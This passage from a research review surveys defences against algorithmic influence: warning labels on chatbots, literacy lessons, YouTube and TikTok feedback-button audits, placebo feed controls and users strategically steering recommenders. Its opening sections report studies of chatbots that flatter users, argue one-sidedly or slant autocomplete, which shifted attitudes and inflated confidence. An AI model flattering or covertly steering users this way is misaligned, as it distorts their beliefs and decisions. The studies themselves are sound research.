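The interface also lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, and intentions to act on its advice by a smaller 0.52. People became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs after the conversation whether or not they had seen the flags.

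Smith and colleagues read all 1,927 messages from the people who had the interface. Users went along with the conversation in 40.5% of messages, disputed the chatbot's claims in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. People who went along more often also moved further towards the chatbot's aim, and people who disputed its claims moved less. Forewarning theory predicts this pattern, but it doesn't show that arguing protected people, because some of those who argued were probably harder to persuade from the start.

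### Why warnings worked in some experiments and not in others

Warning labels did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions, according to Ibrahim and colleagues' account of Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026). Smith and colleagues found that warnings did reduce chatbots' influence in conversations about personal matters such as money and privacy. These results count against the possibility that people can defend their political opinions but not their judgements about their own lives.

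These results fit better with a difference between chatbots that try to change people's minds and chatbots that agree with them. A person who disagrees with a chatbot has a reason to look for flaws in its case, and a warning strengthens that reason. To resist a chatbot that says they behaved well, people have to doubt a conclusion they like. They may not do this even when they recognise the flattery as insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which such flattery still affected people's behaviour.

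This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments differ in many other ways, including the model, the warning and the questions, and the DISARM interface was far more detailed than a banner. A proper test would require the same warning on a chatbot that argues with users and one that agrees with them, with both discussing the same issue.

Warnings also failed with biased writing assistants, which neither argued with users nor praised them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social questions with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their reported attitudes then moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views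 on social issues*. Perhaps people find it hard to dispute a suggestion that completes their own sentence.

Another explanation is that persuasive and flattering chatbots influence people in different ways. Persuasive chatbots change attitudes largely by supplying information. Among the fifteen versions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in their first experiment, those that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87). A warned reader can discount a claim or ask for its source. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the labels did not change that feeling. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), feeling understood was also the main reason why most people preferred a flattering AI.

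Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and there is evidence against it in politics. The third experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately in flattering political chats. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. If the same is true of personal conflicts, the labels failed for some other reason. But validation may matter more in a dispute with a friend, which involves fewer checkable facts than gun control does.

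Chatbots can also argue and flatter at once. In the voice conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), flattery increased people's sense that the chatbot shared their views more when the chatbot argued for a position than when it was neutral. People's ratings of its persuasiveness didn't match the measured changes in their opinions. People who watch for a chatbot that opposes their views may therefore fail to notice when one that seems to agree with them is persuading them.

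Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two other reasons. People may assume that a general warning applies to others, as with the third-person effect, or a label may make them feel they understand the system and can safely rely on it. None of these experiments tested either explanation. Measurement may matter too. Orchinik and Rand recorded each person's views before the conversation and took them into account, which makes small effects easier to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single question, asked only after the conversation, about whether people thought they had been in the right.

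### Lessons and inoculation

Teaching people how chatbots work and fail might prepare them for more situations than warning them about one chatbot. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Some pupils had first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. The others had read only a short general introduction.

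Pupils who had read the full lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling good answers from bad. Pupils who hadn't read it were 25 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, while the gap was only about 14 points for those who had. Even so, pupils who had read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

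These figures are very uncertain because the study had only 36 participants, and other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice and less likely to reject correct advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy lesson improved how pupils managed their use of an LLM in a science task. Practice at checking answers may help more than being told what can go wrong, but no study cited here compares the two.

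Suspicion can leave users worse off even when the chatbot really is sycophantic. The standard chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it favoured the user's first leaning. Yet on the whole it moved people away from those leanings and towards the middle. A version with a much stronger bias (58.7 points) weakened this moderating effect. A user who discounted everything the standard chatbot said because a label warned of flattery would also lose the arguments that were correcting their first impression. Asking the chatbot for the case against their view, or instructing it to flatter less, might keep more of the benefit.

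Inoculation goes further than a warning by refuting a misleading claim before people meet it. Earlier research had found that it can reduce the effect of misinformation on beliefs. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) tested it against dubious expert messages, without any AI involved. Inoculated people were more likely to avoid the unreliable source, but inoculation did not neutralise the misinformation. As with the labels on the flattering chatbot, people seem to have found it easier to avoid a source than to discount what it told them.

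## Feedback buttons and feed settings

If people find it easier to avoid a source than to discount what it tells them, changing what a system shows them may work better than warning them about the system. Most feeds give users some way to change what they see. YouTube users can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a recommendation, dislike a video, or remove it from their watch history. TikTok also has a "Not interested" button, but users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

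A feedback button protects users only if they know about it, the feed responds by showing less of what they rejected, and seeing less of it affects what they want or believe. Audits of YouTube and TikTok have tested whether the feed responds.

### What a press does

A feedback button can set a rule, such as never showing a particular channel, that holds whatever else the user does. It can also send a signal, which the system weighs against all its other data about the user. "Not interested" seems to work mostly as a signal. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the site's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because filtering them could create echo chambers.

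According to *Shape Your Feed*, a paper from Meta (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), pressing "Show less" usually adds an entry to the record of past behaviour that the feed uses to make its predictions. The entry doesn't show whether the user disliked the topic, the person who posted or the tone.

The record also covers what the user has watched, skipped and followed, so one press is only one piece of evidence among many. Suppose a system keeps a score for each topic and shows the topic in proportion to its score. It adds 1 when the user watches a video on the topic and subtracts 4 when the user presses "Not interested". If someone has watched 40 cooking videos, one press lowers their score from 40 to 36, so they see 10% fewer cooking videos. Nine presses in total lower it to 4, so they see 90% fewer. If they then watch another 36 cooking videos, the score returns to 40, which cancels the effect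 of the presses. Real systems learn their weights from data and use much more complicated formulas, but later behaviour can outweigh a press in the same way.

Most people also press these buttons very rarely. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analysed data on about 7,600 people and found that 60% had given negative feedback on at most one in every thousand videos they saw. But everyone who scrolls sends signals by watching. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared simulated viewers who watched every clip for three seconds with others who watched clips relevant to a topic for longer. Although the clips lasted less than a minute, the extra seconds moved recommendations towards the topic, and the difference persisted for all 50 steps the researchers followed.

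### Mozilla's test with real users

Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned what the button did. For some volunteers, it sent YouTube a "Not interested" message. For others, it sent a dislike, blocked the channel or removed the video from their watch history. For a control group, it did nothing.

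Mozilla likens the dummy button to the placebo in a medical trial. Volunteers in the control group also rejected videos they didn't want, but their button sent YouTube no feedback, so their later recommendations show what YouTube would have suggested without it.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 volunteers rejected 30,314 videos, about five each, between December 2021 and June 2022. The researchers paired rejected videos with later recommendations and counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of about 44,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest of the 163 million.

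Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. Disliking prevented only 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. According to Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022), the bad recommendation rate was 39% in the control group, 35% after "Not interested" or a dislike, 28% after removal from the history and 22% after "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla measured these rates on video pairs it considered high-risk, so they don't show what share of a user's whole feed was unwanted.

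In December 2021 one volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week and what happened to her bones. Over the next three months YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories, including ones about people who had drunk a lava lamp or eaten 25 packs of silica gel, and eventually recommended the cookie-dough video too.

Counting every similar video as a failure is a strict test. Mozilla acknowledges that pressing a button once perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and that some of the recommendations may have been reasonable given what people watched afterwards. The volunteers also cared enough about YouTube's recommendations to install the extension. Random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair, but the percentages might differ for less motivated users.

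### Simulated users who press forty times

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a far more encouraging result for the same button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They ran a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers operate simulated accounts and record what the platform shows them. In August 2022, each of 139 accounts watched 40 videos from channels on one topic: the American political left, the political right, the alt-right, or antitheism (active criticism of religion by atheists). These topics' share of the top ten homepage recommendations rose from between 2% and 11% at the start to between 20% and 37% after the 40 videos.

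Each account then repeated a single strategy 40 times. Accounts assigned to "Not interested" looked for a video from one of the topic's channels on the homepage, pressed the button and reloaded the page. If they found none, they just reloaded. On average, the topic's share of the homepage fell by 88%. Antitheist videos fell from 42% of recommendations to 2%, and alt-right videos from 18% to none, but videos from the political left fell only from 28% to 10%.

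The topic didn't fade for accounts that only reloaded the page, which matters because a before-and-after comparison can mislead if the topic would have faded anyway. By the end, it filled an average of 34% of their homepages, compared with 3.5% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". By that comparison, the button removed about 90% of the exposure.

| Action | Real users: similar recommendations prevented | Simulated accounts: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
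|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Removing videos from the watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Disliking | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |

None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. The accounts always checked these recommendations beside the same video on their assigned topic, so similar suggestions were to be expected. Liu and colleagues conclude that these suggestions may depend more on the current video than on the user's past activity. A person who has cleared a topic from their homepage may therefore see it again as soon as they open a friend's link to a video about it.

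Many users also don't know these buttons exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers to represent all adult YouTube users in the US. About 44% did not know about "Not interested", and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about the dislike button, which was one of the weaker options in both tests. Better design could help. In the Mozilla experiment, people were more than twice as likely to give feedback when they had a prominent button for it.

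### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The two tests used the same button differently. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos over several months, which could be on unrelated subjects. The simulated accounts pressed the button up to 40 times within a few hours, always on one topic. In the invented scoring system, one press removes 10% of a topic and nine presses remove 90%, although each press is equally strong.

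The simulated accounts also did nothing that could counteract their button presses. They watched no further videos while pressing, and the presses had to outweigh a history of only the 40 videos just watched. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally, and many had probably been watching for years. Some may have rejected a video on a topic they otherwise liked.

Mozilla counted recommendations beside videos as well as on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect beside videos, so if half of the similar recommendations appeared there, an 88% reduction on the homepage would amount to only 44% overall.

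The results for "Don't recommend channel" support this explanation. They were similar in the two tests, at 43% and 49%, perhaps because blocking a channel works as a rule and doesn't need repeating. When simulated accounts used this button, the channels they had blocked supplied at most 2% of their final homepage recommendations, and nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels. However, the 43% and 49% measure different things, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

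For someone who presses "Not interested" now and then, the 11% figure is probably the better guide. The 88% figure is closer to what a very persistent person could achieve on the homepage if they also stopped watching the topic. Users' impressions fit the Mozilla results better. Survey respondents who had used the buttons rated blocking a channel most effective (4.1 out of 5), followed by removing videos from the history (3.8), "Not interested" (3.4) and disliking (2.5).

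Both tests reflect YouTube as it was in 2022, and the site may now treat these signals differently. Newer audits test other influences on its recommendations. The Shorts audit, for example, tested the effect of watch time, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tests whether reading news articles on other websites changes the YouTube homepage.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

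The most recent detailed test of a "Not interested" button was done on TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) set out to compare accounts that had identical histories but then behaved differently. They recorded the data that one simulated account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok personalised the new accounts' feeds as if they had watched those videos themselves. In a check, four of these clones had about as many cooking videos waiting in their feeds as the original account, and considerably more than accounts with no history.

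TikTok's feed adapted quickly. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 videos from the results, and then watched every cooking video in its feed while skipping everything else. Of its next 200 videos, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. An account focused on sports betting also got 89 videos on its topic, and one focused on fitness got 76, compared with three on each topic for accounts that skipped everything.

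The researchers then tested six clones of a cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them within two seconds, and two marked them "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped (a 47.5% reduction) and 4.75% for those that used the button (an 84.4% reduction). The share for accounts that used the button was not significantly different from that in a feed with no personalisation.

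Kaplan and colleagues then ran a longer experiment five times for each of the three topics. The "Not interested" button reduced exposure significantly more than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, and skipping worked about as well in the other five. The accounts that used the button watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, so the button seems to outweigh watching the same video.

After another 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic without rejecting them, while their twins kept skipping them or pressing the feedback button. The researchers call it a relapse if the account that resumed watching then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

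| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Relapses were less common after "Not interested", perhaps partly because the button had left fewer videos on the topic for the accounts to watch. It is less clear why sports betting came back less often than fitness, since both were equally rare in unpersonalised feeds. With five runs per topic, the difference could be due to chance.

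Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them, so a topic's return isn't always a fault in the feed. But for someone trying to give up betting, a feed that responds to a single evening's lapse could undo the effect of pressing "Not interested" many times. The experiment doesn't show whether a topic comes back without a lapse, because no account stopped pressing the button and then only skipped videos on the topic.

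Real users may get weaker results because, as Kaplan and colleagues point out, they are less persistent than simulated accounts and have many interests at once. But people may also take up a new interest, which would help push the old topic out. None of the simulated accounts did this.

Even a large reduction can disappoint users. At 4.75%, someone who scrolls through 200 videos a day still sees nine or ten about cooking, which may be too many for a person avoiding the subject for their mental health. The true number is probably higher, because the language model that classified the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a test. TikTok users who complain that the button doesn't work may be describing the same effect the researchers measured.

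These figures may also become outdated quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits after about three years and got substantially different results. Watching videos now had the strongest effect on recommendations, whereas one of the original studies had found that following an account did. Some of the change may have come from the method, since TikTok's data on the simulated accounts suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of their likes and follows. Choosing a different measure could also completely change the findings.

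### Telling the feed what to show

Some newer settings let people describe what they want to see, which they can't do with a "Not interested" button. Instagram has a page where users choose topics for their feeds, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026). In the Meta system that Xu and colleagues describe, users can type or speak more specific requests, such as more technology news but no hype about AI. The system adds these requests to a written profile of the user's preferences, and a language model then scores how well each candidate post matches the profile.

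The system removes posts that score below a set threshold, so a strong objection works as a rule. It ranks the remaining posts by a combined score:

final score = α × match with stated preferences + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The weight α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the user's request counts relative to predicted engagement. Suppose a user asks for more gardening. A gardening post scores 0.8 for matching the request and 0.4 for predicted engagement, while a celebrity post scores 0.2 and 0.9. If α is 0.5, the gardening post ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.55. If α is 0.3, the celebrity post ranks first, by 0.69 to 0.52. A user who sees the celebrity post first can't tell whether the system misinterpreted the request or gave it too little weight.

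Xu and colleagues report that the system made feeds more relevant and improved users' sentiment in experiments on live traffic. This is encouraging for people who want a different feed, though users may feel better about a feed for reasons other than its content.

### Controls that only feel effective

The best-known test of a placebo control on social media is *The Illusion of Control*, by Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018). They gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust the popularity of posts in a Twitter feed but actually randomised the posts. People with the slider were about 1 point more satisfied, on a 7-point scale, than people with no setting. Participants easily found explanations for posts that didn't fit the setting they had chosen.

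In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason and found a much smaller effect. They randomly assigned 762 Americans to browse a Twitter feed for a minute under one of five conditions: a working popularity slider, a fake slider that shuffled the posts, a button that only swapped the first two threads, no setting with posts in chronological order, or no setting with posts in random order.

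Average satisfaction differed most between people with the working slider and people with a random feed and no setting, and that difference was only about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale. The fake slider therefore had an even smaller effect on the average person who was offered it. However, only 28% of those people used it, and the researchers found a small increase in satisfaction among people who used either slider.

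The researchers tested four explanations for why a fake control might please people. The "expectations" explanation is that people expect the slider to improve the feed, so using it makes them feel in control and therefore more satisfied. The "clicking" explanation is that people have learned to find clicking satisfying, whatever it does. The "sovereignty" explanation is that people like having a control even if they never touch it. The "randomness" explanation is that shuffling actually improves the feed by making it more varied.

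| Explanation | Effect tested | Estimated odds ratio | Probability of a meaningful increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Using the fake slider, on feeling in control | 1.5 | 92% |
| Clicking | Using the swap button, on satisfaction | 1.0 | 25% |
| Sovereignty | Having a slider but not using it, on feeling in control | 0.91 | 9% |
| Randomness | Seeing a random feed, on satisfaction | 0.96 | 11% |

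An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and Hsu and colleagues counted anything above 1.1 as a meaningful increase. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. People who felt more in control were also more satisfied. The estimated odds ratio for the working slider was 1.3, slightly lower than for the fake one, so people could learn little about whether the slider worked from how in control they felt.

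The evidence for expectations is indirect. Hsu and colleagues didn't ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis didn't capture.

Most participants in the main experiment saw posts on topics they had selected, not their own Twitter feeds. The researchers therefore analysed 123 people who used their own feeds, most of them from two follow-up experiments. In this group, about three fifths of those offered the fake slider used it. Average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no setting. Merely having a slider seemed to make people feel more in control, but those who left it alone were no more satisfied.

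The original slider may have had a stronger effect because it had an unintended use. Vaccaro and colleagues showed people ten posts at a time, so people could move the slider to see more, while Hsu and colleagues' participants could just keep scrolling. Neither study provides much evidence about "Not interested", which gives no immediate sign of whether it has worked.

Besides trusting controls that don't work, users can give up on controls that partly work. More than a third of the YouTube users Mozilla surveyed felt that using the controls hadn't changed their recommendations at all, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls are Ineffective*. Yet in Mozilla's experiment every type of feedback had some effect, and blocking a channel prevented 43% of similar recommendations. Users can't see what the feed would have contained without their feedback, so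 they may notice the unwanted videos that still appear without realizing that others were kept out.

### When control makes people reveal more

A feeling of control can also change how people behave. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein studied what they call the control paradox. According to Hsu and colleagues' summary, people with more detailed control over sharing their information chose to share more of it.

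Letting users choose separately who can see their photos, relationship status and location may reassure them enough to fill in details they would otherwise have left blank. But these settings may only limit what other users can see, and leave the company free to use the details for personalisation. Facebook once offered a "Friends Only" setting but still shared the data covered by it with outside apps that the user's friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. Hsu and colleagues also mention Facebook users who believed that opting out of personalised ads stopped the company from tracking them.

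If feedback buttons reassure people in the same way, they could increase a feed's influence while reducing exposure to one topic. A person who feels in charge of a feed may scroll for longer or explain their preferences in more detail, giving the system more data it could use to hold their attention. The audits of YouTube and TikTok did not test this. Even a control that works as promised collects information. Someone who asks Meta's system for fewer dieting videos has told the company something it might not have learned from their scrolling.

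### Less exposure may not mean less influence

The audits measured only what feeds showed, so they don't establish whether the controls affected what people came to want. Simulated accounts have no preferences to change, and Mozilla's experiment with real people tracked only their recommendations. The controls could therefore reduce a feed's influence on preferences by a smaller or larger share than the 84% fall in cooking videos. In Kalra's experiment in India, seeing fewer toxic posts didn't detectably change people's political attitudes.

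Influence may fall by less than exposure if people look for the same material elsewhere, or if the first few videos have already had most of the effect. It may fall by more if the remaining videos are too few to keep an interest alive. When a user presses "Not interested", the system also chooses what to show instead. A user who removes betting videos may see more about cryptocurrency trading, and an audit that counted only betting videos would record this as a success.

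Researchers could extend Mozilla's method to test whether feedback buttons reduce a feed's influence on users. They could again randomly assign people working or dummy buttons, and survey both groups about their interests and opinions before they start and some months later. If the working button reduced influence, the two groups' answers should diverge. The dummy button would also help separate the effect of a changed feed from the effect of believing that one has changed it.

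## Behaving strategically towards the algorithm, alone or in groups

Suppose a listener enjoys a pop song but skips it after a few seconds because she expects that playing it to the end would fill her feed with similar songs. She is behaving strategically, which means acting differently than she otherwise would in order to change what an algorithm shows her later. Unlike pressing a feedback button, this works through implicit signals, such as skips, that the system collects anyway.

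A user who skips a video she would enjoy benefits only if the system responds as she expects and the better recommendations are worth more to her than the enjoyment she gave up. Systems do seem to respond. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, accounts that skipped cooking videos were later shown about half as many of them as accounts that kept watching. But the accounts were simulated, so the audit can't show whether better recommendations make up for the lost enjoyment for a person.

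### People try to steer their recommendations

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave strategically towards a recommendation algorithm. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. At the start, they told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about what music the general population likes.

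Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song (dwell time). A third group received no new information. The player actually chose songs at random whatever people did, so differences in the music can't explain differences in behaviour.

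People who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, while people who had heard about dwell time rated 6.4. The group that had heard about neither fell in between. Average dwell time did not differ detectably between the three groups. There is weak evidence (p = 0.06) that people who had heard about dwell time varied it more from song to song, as they would if they were playing favourites for longer and cutting other songs short.

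Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent about a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have used the session more to inform the algorithm than to enjoy the music.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. For example, people who had heard about dwell time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. But if people adapted to get better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. Perhaps some participants were following habits from Spotify, or just being helpful.

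The study does not show that strategic behaviour succeeds. It could not have improved the music during the sessions, because the songs were chosen at random. Cen and colleagues leave the question of whether it makes users better off to future work.

They also asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in everyday life. About 47% described clear strategic behaviour, 28% described none, and the rest gave unclear answers. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". These percentages are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it counted as strategic varied across ten sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

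Other surveys suggest the behaviour is common. About 60% of the 100 TikTok users in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) said they did something to influence their feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 62 of 100 people said they had deliberately avoided interacting with something to see less of it. By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly not behave strategically. The surveys and this prediction may both be right if many people occasionally try to influence their feeds but few plan far ahead.

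### When a sacrifice pays off

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) presents a mathematical model of users who can choose whether to start something but not how long it then holds their attention. Planning ahead matters a great deal in this model. In one example, a person puts on music while working. Calm music helps them concentrate. Their favourite singer distracts them but keeps them listening longer, which earns the platform more money. If enough other users want the singer, the platform will recommend the singer first.

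Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 points to this person and the singer is worth 8. If they refuse the singer once, they lose 8 points, but the algorithm learns what they want and recommends calm music from then on. Over T recommendations, always accepting the singer yields 8T points, and refusing once yields 10(T − 1). Refusing is better only if T is greater than 5. In general, the person has to look ahead further than

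value of the better content ÷ (value of the better content − value of the tempting content)

If the singer is worth 9 points, the threshold rises to 10 recommendations, because each later improvement is smaller. People who don't look that far ahead keep accepting the singer, and the platform gets the behaviour it wants. Real users probably need to look further ahead than the formula implies. In the model, one refusal is enough only because the algorithm is given each type of user's behaviour in advance.

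Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort to send can make it easier for users to steer the algorithm. Suppose the person can press a button that takes 1 point of effort and shows the algorithm what type of user they are, and the singer holds their attention twice as long as calm music. After pressing it, they can accept the singer almost half the time and still make calm music the more profitable recommendation. Their first step now yields about 3 points (half of 8, minus 1) instead of none, and the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

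Steering can also benefit the platform. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on a few unusual comedy videos that they would enjoy, because the clicks would mislead the platform about their main interests. Both the user and the platform end up better off than if the user had clicked on everything they liked.

### When many people steer at once

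One person's strategy can make things worse for others, because platforms interpret each user's behaviour by comparing it with other people's. Haupt and colleagues study this with a signalling game, a model in which people's actions reveal information about them. The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing histories into recommendations. Users know the rule and choose what to watch during a trial phase. The platform then infers each user's type and recommends content to match. It aims to recommend content that users will enjoy, but it wrongly assumes that their choices in the trial phase reflect their tastes.

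A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 180 football fans and 120 hikers join a video app. Everyone gets 10 points from a clip about their own interest, 9 from a comedy clip, and none from a clip about the other group's interest. The app shows each newcomer one clip, which is equally likely to be about football, comedy or hiking. It records what people watch but not what they skip. It then shows each person three more clips, all on one subject.

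If everyone watches what they enjoy, the app can identify the people who watched football or hiking. Another 100 people watched comedy and 100 watched nothing. Each of these two groups contains 60 football fans and 40 hikers. The app shows all 200 people comedy, which is nearly as good for them as their favourite subject.

Now suppose that hikers skip comedy to avoid being mistaken for football fans. The app then classifies comedy as something hikers don't like, and anyone who watches it as a football fan. The people who watched nothing are now 80 hikers and 60 fans, so the app gives them hiking clips. A hiker who watches a comedy clip gains 9 points but then gets three football clips, worth nothing, instead of three hiking clips, worth 30. So each hiker has a good reason to skip comedy as long as the others do.

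| Average points per person | First clip | Later clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if nobody skips comedy | 6.3 | 28.0 | 34.3 |
| Hikers, if hikers skip comedy | 3.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Football fans, if hikers skip comedy | 6.3 | 20.0 | 26.3 |

Hikers end up slightly worse off than if none of them had skipped comedy. Football fans lose more, because a third of them saw a hiking clip first, skipped it, and now get hiking clips. But who gains depends on the numbers. If comedy were worth only 5 points, an app that couldn't tell the groups apart would show football to everyone it was unsure about. Hikers would then gain a lot by skipping comedy, and football fans would lose.

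In Haupt and colleagues' example, minority users skip mainstream content that they like and watch niche content even when they don't like it, so their behavior is more stereotypical than their tastes. Majority users watch what they enjoy. The survey of TikTok users suggests that stereotypes guide people's strategies. When the researchers asked participants what to watch to see less make-up content, most chose American football in one scenario and weightlifting in another. More than half of the explanations for such choices relied on traditional ideas about gender.

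As a remedy, the platform could promise that watching mainstream content won't affect recommendations. Hikers could then watch comedy without worrying, but the platform would have less evidence about what people want. About 30% of the TikTok users said they would watch different things if the app had a private mode, sometimes things they like but don't want filling their feeds.

### Decoys and false data

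Users can also obfuscate their profiles by adding false interests. One participant told Cen and colleagues that they click "like" on YouTube videos they don't enjoy, subscribe to dozens of channels and leave videos playing in an empty room. They hope to keep the algorithm from inferring what they want, and they find the videos they do want through their subscriptions. AdNauseam, a browser extension, automates a similar tactic by clicking on adverts in the background.

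Random decoys may hide less than people expect. Suppose someone has clicked on 40 betting videos and 10 cooking videos, so betting makes up 80% of their clicks. They then add 50 decoy clicks spread evenly over ten subjects, including these two. Betting falls to 45% but still has at least three times as many clicks as any other subject, so a system that recommends the most-clicked subject will still recommend betting. Putting all 50 decoys into gardening would hide the betting, but the system would then recommend gardening videos they may not want.

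A platform may also discard clicks that look automated, as TikTok may have done with some of the likes and follows in Mosnar and colleagues' audit. The answers that Cen and colleagues collected show that people use decoys, but not whether decoys make their profiles less accurate.

Keeping real data out of a profile avoids some of these problems. Several participants used private browsing for things they didn't want to affect their recommendations, and one kept many YouTube accounts so that links from friends wouldn't affect the main one. These tactics may protect the profile, but they don't reduce the influence of the videos people watch.

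### How large a group has to be

A single user's decoys mostly affect that user's own recommendations. A group of users can try to change what a system learns about everyone by agreeing to alter their data in the same way. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action, and much of the research on it builds on a 2023 framework by Hardt and colleagues.

*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) restates the framework. A fraction α of users change their data according to a shared strategy, and the company trains its model on the resulting mixture:

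training data = α × the group's altered data + (1 − α) × everyone else's data

The group's success, S(α), measures how far the trained model does what the group wants. The critical mass is the smallest α that reaches a chosen level of success.

The critical mass depends on how much other data the group has to outweigh, so no single percentage is enough for every purpose. Suppose an obscure song appears in only five playlists and a different song follows it each time. If two fans both add the same new song after it, that new song can become the one that most often follows it. Adding the new song after a hit that appears in 50,000 playlists will probably make no difference.

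*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tests this idea on a model that the streaming service Deezer has used to continue people's playlists. The researchers trained the model on Spotify playlists. They then simulated groups of fans who each added one song by a little-known artist to a playlist. In one strategy, fans put the song straight after the least popular song in their playlist, where it had little competition. In another, they put it just before a song that appeared in many of the group's playlists, so that their efforts reinforced each other.

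A group with only 60 playlists could get a song recommended up to 25 times as often as expected from its share of the training data. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective, so coordination mattered as well as numbers. The absolute effect was still small. If 60 playlists are 0.006% of the data, a 25-fold amplification means the model recommends the song for about 0.15% of other playlists.

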